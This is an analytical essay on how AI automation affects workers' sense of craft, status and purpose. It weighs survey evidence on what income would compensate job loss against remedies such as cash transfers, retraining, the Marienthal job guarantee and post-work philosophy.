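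In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) proposes a sturdier basis for status. Mathematicians used to let success on hard problems settle what mattered. Now that proofs are easy to produce, he argues, they should openly decide what they value, because most theorems have no practical use and matter only as much as people think they do. If alchemy made gold easy to produce, appraisers would be right to lower its value, and mathematicians are likewise doing their job when they stop admiring proofs that are now easy to produce. Braverman writes that people set the standard of value rather than competing with a machine.

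This can protect identity, since no machine can overrule a community about what it values. It protects status less well. Mathematicians can agree to admire elegant explanations, but students, governments and neighbours have their own standards, and many of them admired mathematicians for solving hard problems. Braverman separates complaints about money from complaints about prestige, and thinks the money is a minor issue because the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. That argument doesn't extend to illustrators and software developers, who are far more numerous. Braverman also accepts that a community can be a credible judge only while many of its members still do the work.

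### Are people grieving for their craft?

Many writers describe the loss of a craft as grief. In *Grief in the AI Age*, Frost, a web designer, applies the five stages of grief to designers and developers. Frost hears professionals ask what their careers were for if software can make a website in seconds. Baker writes of being angry, in mourning and excited at the same time. The physics blog 4gravitons predicts "more personal AI apocalypses", in which people feel that their own world is ending and have to work out how to go on.

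Such accounts are good evidence of the feeling and of what people miss. Yu, for example, misses a conversation with other minds across the centuries, which pay couldn't replace and a survey question about job satisfaction probably wouldn't detect. The accounts also show that loss and pleasure come together, often in one person on the same day, so a study that recorded only the sadness would misdescribe Moshkovitz, Tomokiyo and Raju.

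Personal essays about grief over a craft can't show how common that grief is or how long it lasts. People who publish them care about their craft more than most and write for readers who feel the same. Many are well established, so the young people with the most to lose may be underrepresented. The five stages of grief add little, since grieving people don't reliably pass through them in order, as Frost acknowledges. Fear of losing income is also hard to separate from sorrow over the craft, and someone who feels both may call the mixture grief.

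Wolfe, who runs a nonprofit that helps people to grieve together, goes further and warns of a "psychological crisis of grief" in American companies. The evidence offered includes a Gallup study in which employees of firms that use AI extensively were more likely to report a worsening workplace culture, the Microsoft figure on looking replaceable, and the nonprofit's own research on losses other than death. None of these measured grief over AI, so they don't establish that there is such a crisis.

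The large surveys have mostly asked what people expect. In Elon University's October survey, 65% of US adults agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of work, as did 61% of those who had used a chatbot or similar model in the past week. These respondents were judging how other people would react to something that may never happen. An earlier Elon survey, *Public fears about the impact of AI systems*, also found that adults expected AI to do more harm than good to self-identity, meaning and purpose over the next decade. Meanwhile, two thirds of workers in the October survey were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training.

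To find out whether people are losing their occupational identity, researchers would have to ask the same workers every year how central their occupation is to who they are, how they think others rank it, and whether they still feel skilled. They would need to ask separately about money worries, and compare workers whose tasks AI has taken over with similar workers whose tasks it hasn't. It would also help to include people who took up a craft because AI made it easier, such as Church.

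Shiller's history is a reason not to judge the size of the problem by the number of essays about it. For more than two centuries, people have worried about what machines do to the meaning of work. In 1785 a farmer wrote in a Connecticut newspaper that he had once found the farm dull and thought of selling it, but that owning his land and hearing his wife praise his straight furrows made the work pleasant. Shiller imagines that the farmer would not have entirely welcomed a machine that did his ploughing. Fears of automation spread widely in the 1960s, and in 1966 the economist Herbert Simon foresaw that machines might replace doctors, company presidents and professors. In Shiller's account, such stories spread like epidemics, fade and return in a new form, so a story can become more popular even if the harm it describes has not grown.

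But the fears were not groundless. Factories did ruin many handloom weavers, and a story can fade because the people it was about have died. Simon's forecast looks much less fanciful in 2026 than it did in 1986.

### Lost status and politics

People who feel they have lost standing may vote differently because of it. Shiller suggests that the rise of populism and nationalism may be related to past technological unemployment and to stories about lost self-esteem.

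In *The Politics of Social Status* (2017), Noam Gidron and Peter Hall compared surveys from some twenty rich democracies and found that people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder were more likely to support the populist right. In many of these countries, men without a university degree had fallen on that ladder relative to other people since the late 1980s. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer followed workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain and concluded that fear of social decline drew people in routine jobs to right-wing populist parties more than material hardship did. These are correlations, and some voters may also believe they have lost respect because the party they support told them so.

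The workers in these studies mostly had routine jobs and little higher education, while many of the people whose skills AI is now making less scarce are graduates. Graduates have other sources of respect and may protest in other ways, as the Association for Human Mathematics did. If Kurer is right about what motivates voters, though, unemployment figures would give little warning of a backlash, because many of the voters most inclined to join it would still have their jobs.

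## What money and other remedies can replace

A government can replace a lost salary with a monthly payment of the same size. It is less clear whether extra money or anything else would make up for losing a craft, colleagues or standing. One way to find out is to ask people how much income they would want in return for giving up their jobs.

### What people would take to leave

For *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the polling organisation More in Common put this question to 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. As an AI developer, Google DeepMind has a stake in this debate, but the paper's conclusion that cash may not be enough to compensate people doesn't obviously serve its interests.

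Workers first rated how much they valued aspects of work such as pay, a sense of purpose, belonging and recognition from others. Jacobs grouped the answers into four motives and assigned each worker the one they had rated highest. "Intrinsic" workers, for example, cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society.

The survey then offered people a guaranteed income if they left their current job. The offer started at 60% of their salary, with health care, pension and paid leave unchanged, and rose by ten percentage points each time they refused, up to 120%.

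| Main motive | Share of workers | Median answer, leaving out those who refused every offer | Median answer, counting them | Refused 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 80% of salary | 90% | 23% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| Community | 23% | 70% | 80% | 17% |
| Status | 17% | 60% | 70% | 17% |

Just over half of workers had accepted by the time the offer reached 80% of their salary, and about 75% had accepted at 100%. A fifth turned down even 120%.

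So most people would give up their job for enough money. Even among intrinsic workers, at least half said they would leave in exchange for 90% of their salary or less. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but might not make up for what they lose besides income. This conclusion fits the minority who refused every offer much better than it fits the majority.

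Neither expected pay rises nor current earnings seem to explain why a minority refused the guaranteed income. If people refused because they expected rises that the guarantee wouldn't match, the young should have asked for the most, but workers under 30 asked for the least. Refusal was also about as common among low earners as among high earners. Some people may not have believed in the guarantee, though, and because the offers stopped at 120%, nobody knows how many would have accepted 150%.

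The shares of the four motives are less reliable than they look. Nearly a third of the classified workers gave two or three motives the same top score, and Jacobs broke these ties in favour of the motive that fewer people rated that highly. Someone who thought pay and purpose equally important was usually put in the intrinsic group. A different rule would have classified more people as working mainly for pay. The Indian respondents, 77% of whom had degrees, are also unrepresentative of Indian workers. Their refusal rate was 29%, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries.

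Someone's motive also does little to predict how much money they would accept. Among people who accepted an offer, intrinsic workers wanted only 1.9 points of salary more than those who work for pay, after adjusting for income, occupation, country and other differences. If everyone who refused had accepted exactly 120%, the gap would be 4.6 points. On an American salary of $60,000, those gaps are about $1,100 and $2,750 a year.

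Leaving a job doesn't always mean giving up work. When asked separately what they would do if made redundant with a basic income, 55% of status-driven workers said they would look for paid work or start a business, as did 46% of intrinsic workers and 39% of those who work for pay. Some of those who accepted 60% may have seen the money as a chance to find a better job. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them accepted less, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of fear. They may value a job less if it could soon disappear, or pessimists may both expect to be replaced and settle for less.

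### Two people on the same salary

The theory behind the survey comes down to a short formula, here in terms of money per year:

lowest acceptable income = salary + value of what the job gives besides pay − value of what life without the job gives besides money

If someone earns €40,000 a year and would give up the job for €32,000 a year, then, leaving money aside, life without the job must be worth €8,000 a year more to them than life with it.

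Suppose Iris and Stefan both earn €40,000 at the same publishing house. Iris processes royalty payments and Stefan edits novels. AI takes over both jobs, and a public scheme pays each their full salary for the rest of their working lives.

| Hypothetical example, change per year | Iris | Stefan |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −€40,000 | −€40,000 |
| Guaranteed income | +€40,000 | +€40,000 |
| Loss of purpose, colleagues and standing | −€3,000 | −€15,000 |
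| Relief from strain, boredom and commuting | +€6,000 | +€2,000 |
| Extra free time | +€5,000 | +€4,000 |
| **Total** | **+€8,000** | **−€9,000** |

In the survey, Iris would have accepted a replacement income of 80% of her salary. Stefan would have needed €49,000, about 122% of his salary, and would have refused every offer. Replacing their full salaries would therefore leave Iris better off and Stefan worse off.

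Paying each of them €49,000 a year would fully compensate Stefan, but it would give Iris €17,000 more than she needs to break even. The scheme can't easily pay them different amounts, because Iris would gain by claiming to love her job as much as Stefan loves his. Most of the gains from automation go to customers and shareholders, so even a payment of 100% would probably need broad taxes.

### Choosing to leave and losing a job

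If most people would leave work for less than their full pay, it seems odd that unemployment makes people so unhappy, even apart from the lost income.

Part of the answer is that the survey offered a choice. Iris would accept the offer and Stefan would refuse it, but both would lose their jobs in a layoff. The offer also came with a guarantee, while an unemployed person doesn't know how long the money will last or what the next job will pay. Someone who accepts a generous official scheme may feel less shame than someone who can't find work, just as long-term unemployed Germans felt better about their lives once they had retired.

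People may also be wrong about what they would enjoy. Few of the respondents are likely to have lived for years on a full salary without a job, and the first month of that life is easier to imagine than the third year. Jacobs warns that people may instead overstate their attachment to work, because they give up nothing by doing so in a survey. In the Bangladeshi refugee camps, where the choice was real, most workers agreed to continue without pay, but they had far fewer other ways to fill their time than most people in Jacobs's survey.

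*Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief for the economists' network Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (EfIP), argues that if well-being means getting more of what one wants, a benefit with a work requirement can never be better for the recipient than the same benefit without one, since anybody who wants a job can still take one. Evidence that work is good for people therefore doesn't justify forcing them to work. The argument depends on people knowing what is good for them and on jobs being available. It also applies only when people are offered something they can turn down. Stefan has gained money but lost the option of keeping his job, so the argument can't show that he is fine.

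### Cash

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest American trial of a guaranteed income, which ran from 2020 to 2023. The trial gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40.

The money only slightly changed how much people worked. According to *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, recipients in their twenties worked just under two hours a week less than they otherwise would have, and extra time spent on education made up for most of the difference. The trial detected no effect on employment among people in their thirties. Single parents were about four percentage points more likely to have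 left their jobs by the end of the trial, according to The 19th (2024), an American news site. Some of them probably used the money to look after their children.

The trial is good evidence that people who receive a modest guaranteed income mostly keep working. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jacobs's survey, in which three quarters of workers would leave their jobs in exchange for their full salary. The trial paid $12,000 a year, which few households can live on, and nobody had to give up a job to get it. It provides little evidence about people like Stefan, who have lost their wages and would live on the payment.

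For a displaced worker, the clearest benefit of cash is time. With $1,000 a month, a dismissed claims handler can turn down the first bad job offer or finish a course. OpenResearch, the organisation behind the trial, writes that cash alone cannot fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing. Cash alone cannot make up for the loss of a craft either.

### Retraining

Retraining is meant to restore a person's earning power, which cash does not do. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.6 million spells in US government training programmes from 2012 to 2023, comparing trainees from AI-exposed occupations with similar people who received only job-search help.

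Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations exposed to AI, but by about a quarter less than it raised the earnings of trainees from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. This is evidence against the common advice that everyone whose job AI threatens should learn to work in AI.

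These results are more encouraging than pessimistic accounts of retraining suggest, but nearly all the training took place before AI agents were in wide use, and the gains were concentrated in the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. Trainees may also have been more determined than the people who only got help with their job search, and matching on past pay and occupation can't fully remove that difference.

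Age also limits the benefit. Suppose a course costs a worker €10,000 in fees and missed pay, then raises her earnings by €2,000 a year. If she takes it at 30, she recovers the cost by 35 and gains for another three decades, but if she takes it at 61, she would retire before breaking even.

Even successful retraining may not make up for the non-monetary loss. A translator who mainly wanted interesting work and respected colleagues could find both in a new occupation, but one who wanted to translate would have to do it outside work.

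### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

A job guarantee addresses the loss of routine, company and purpose by giving people work. Austria has tested one in Marienthal, the village whose unemployed workers Marie Jahoda studied in the 1930s. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a paid job to every resident who had been out of work for more than a year. People who refused an offer kept their full unemployment benefits, according to a briefing by INET Oxford, a research institute at the University of Oxford.

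In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2022) randomly divided the scheme's participants into two groups with different starting dates and compared people already in the programme with people still waiting. They also compared participants with similar people in other towns, and the two methods gave very close estimates. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply. Total unemployment fell slightly less, which suggests that the scheme didn't mainly move people from one kind of unemployment to another.

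Participants had more money, felt happier and more in control of their lives, and had more meaningful contact with others, according to INET Oxford. The briefing forecast a cost of €29,841 per person per year, against roughly €30,000 for a year of Austrian unemployment benefits. Providing a job for about the cost of a benefit is very good value if it holds up elsewhere, but that depends on how generous the benefits are. In a country that pays the long-term unemployed €8,000 a year, the same job would cost nearly €22,000 a year more than the benefit.

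People who were still waiting to start work already reported higher well-being, status and social inclusion than comparable people in other towns who weren't eligible. Routine and colleagues can't explain the difference, since these people hadn't started yet. The prospect of a secure job must have helped, either because of the expected income or because they no longer saw themselves as people nobody would hire.

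This experiment, unlike the one in Bangladesh, can't separate the value of the work from the value of the extra pay. It also covered only one small town and people who had been unemployed for at least a year, for whom almost any decent job was an improvement. A guaranteed job would give Stefan colleagues and a timetable, but it wouldn't give him back his craft unless it involved editing novels.

Many people would still choose the job. In a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, reported by TIME (2026), 52% preferred a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with guaranteed incomes. The survey averaged fewer than 20 people per country, so the figures can't represent world opinion. Those who chose jobs may also have doubted that governments would keep paying people who do nothing in return. The choice is partly artificial, because the Marienthal program offered people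 a job and kept paying benefits to those who didn't want one.

### Better jobs and a say over what AI takes

Cash, retraining and guaranteed jobs come after someone has lost work. For people who keep their jobs, employers can try to prevent the loss of what they value in their work. Susskind's *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) reviews research in which people worked harder and were more satisfied when their jobs met their needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships, and when they thought their employer treated them fairly.

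The best experimental evidence on redesign is the writing study by Lee and colleagues, which suggests that people should write the first draft themselves and then improve it with AI. An employer could adopt that order of work at little expense but would lose some speed, which a firm may feel it can't give up if its competitors let AI write the first draft.

People disagree about which tasks are worth keeping, and giving workers a say over which ones AI takes allows for that. Clara, the illustrator in the earlier example, and her colleague Ben would hand different tasks to AI. No manager could work out their preferences from a job description, but each of them could explain their own in a minute.

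The evidence for giving workers a say is weaker than for the other remedies. Industrial robots harmed mental health more in the United States than in Germany, where unions are stronger. This may be a sign that a say helps, but many other differences between the two countries could explain it. Consultation also can't save a task if customers will no longer pay for a person to do it, and it does nothing for Rosa, the audio describer, whose loss came from a machine her employer never bought.

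### Whether a state may favour work

Susskind argues that a society with too little work would face two separate problems, how to give people money and how to give them purpose. A basic income and a job guarantee both address the first problem, but they differ on the second. Anyone who prefers the guarantee because it would give people purpose is assuming that work provides meaning and that other activities are a poor substitute.

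Susskind thinks neither assumption is safe. When researchers asked adults in 17 rich countries what made their lives meaningful, only 25% mentioned their occupation. Attitudes to work have also varied enormously over time. Aristotle thought the life of an artisan was unfit for a citizen, and Thebes is said to have barred from public office anyone who had been in trade within the past ten years.

This is a problem for liberal political philosophy, which commonly holds that the state should be neutral about what makes a life good. On this view, governments should let people pursue their own ideals and not reward the hard-working over the contemplative. Susskind distinguishes strong neutrality, under which policies must help every way of life equally, from weak neutrality, under which policies may have unequal effects as long as the government doesn't adopt them *because* it thinks one way of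 life is better. Pensions violate strong neutrality by encouraging people to take their leisure in old age, but they are compatible with weak neutrality because governments introduced them to provide an income.

While there are plenty of jobs, a state that is neutral about what a good life involves can let people choose between better pay and more interesting work in the labour market. Susskind argues that if AI removed most jobs, the state could no longer avoid taking a side. Creating jobs would favour work, and declining to create them would favour family life, politics or leisure. Nobody could fully justify either policy without saying what a good life involves, so even weak neutrality would fail.

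That conclusion seems too strong. A government could defend a job guarantee by pointing out that many citizens want jobs and can't get them. It wouldn't have to claim that work is the best use of a life, just as it can build football pitches without believing that football is better than chess. John Rawls, a leading liberal philosopher, came close to this in 1996 when he suggested that society might have to act as employer of last resort, because a lack of meaningful work destroys people's self-respect. A state could also offer a choice, as Marienthal did.

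Susskind's point still holds in a weaker form, because someone has to set the amounts. If the guaranteed job pays €30,000 and the benefit is €12,000, the government has made staying at home cost €18,000. Neutrality was meant to avoid the question of whether that difference is fair payment for effort or a penalty for preferring another kind of life.

### Whether people need paid work at all

The philosopher John Danaher, among others, thinks a world without much work could be a good one, in which people find purpose in games, friendship, art and learning. A game in this sense is what the philosopher Bernard Suits called a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", such as chess.

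In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns list five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaning and social contribution. They argue that people get the last four from jobs only because they spend so much of their time at work. With a basic income, an athlete could still strive for excellence, and people could find community in a choir or a church and meaning in politics or religion.

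Social contribution is different, because Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work, paid or unpaid, as activity that meets other people's needs. If robots built all the houses, a group of friends could still build one for fun, but nobody would need them to. Someone who values being needed would lose something that no hobby could replace. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest, however, that being needed might matter less in a world where people no longer depended on one another's labour. They also expect people to keep doing care work that requires affection, such as raising a child or keeping an old person company, and argue that everyone should share it.

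*After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, points to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who didn't work for pay or look to work for meaning. But aristocrats had high status, partly because so many other people had less of it, and a basic income wouldn't give a displaced payroll clerk the same status.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Susskind quotes, argues that "good jobs, not redistribution" give people purpose. The usual evidence for this view is the unemployed of Marienthal, who borrowed fewer library books despite having unlimited time to read, and who dropped out of political parties. But they were also poor, had lost their jobs against their will and lived in a country where respectable adults were expected to work. Susskind doubts that findings from societies built around work would hold in one that wasn't.

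A deeper objection is that people can't simply pick a new purpose, because their society supplies the ideals they live by. The philosopher Jonathan Lear studied the Crow, a Native American nation whose life had centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. After they moved to a reservation, they could do neither, so nobody could be a good Crow as they understood it. Their chief Plenty Coups said, "After this nothing happened." If paid work organises modern lives in a similar way, losing it might leave people unsure what to aim for, however much free time and money they had. The comparison is strained, since the Crow also lost their land, their freedom to move and much else at once, but it does explain why a list of alternative hobbies might not give people a new purpose.

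Althorpe and Finneron-Burns are explicitly writing about a distant future in which machines do most paid and unpaid work. Their most reassuring argument is that being needed would matter less once nobody was needed. This doesn't help a translator who loses her clients in 2026, because her neighbours still go to work and depend on one another's labour, and they may well ask what she does for a living.
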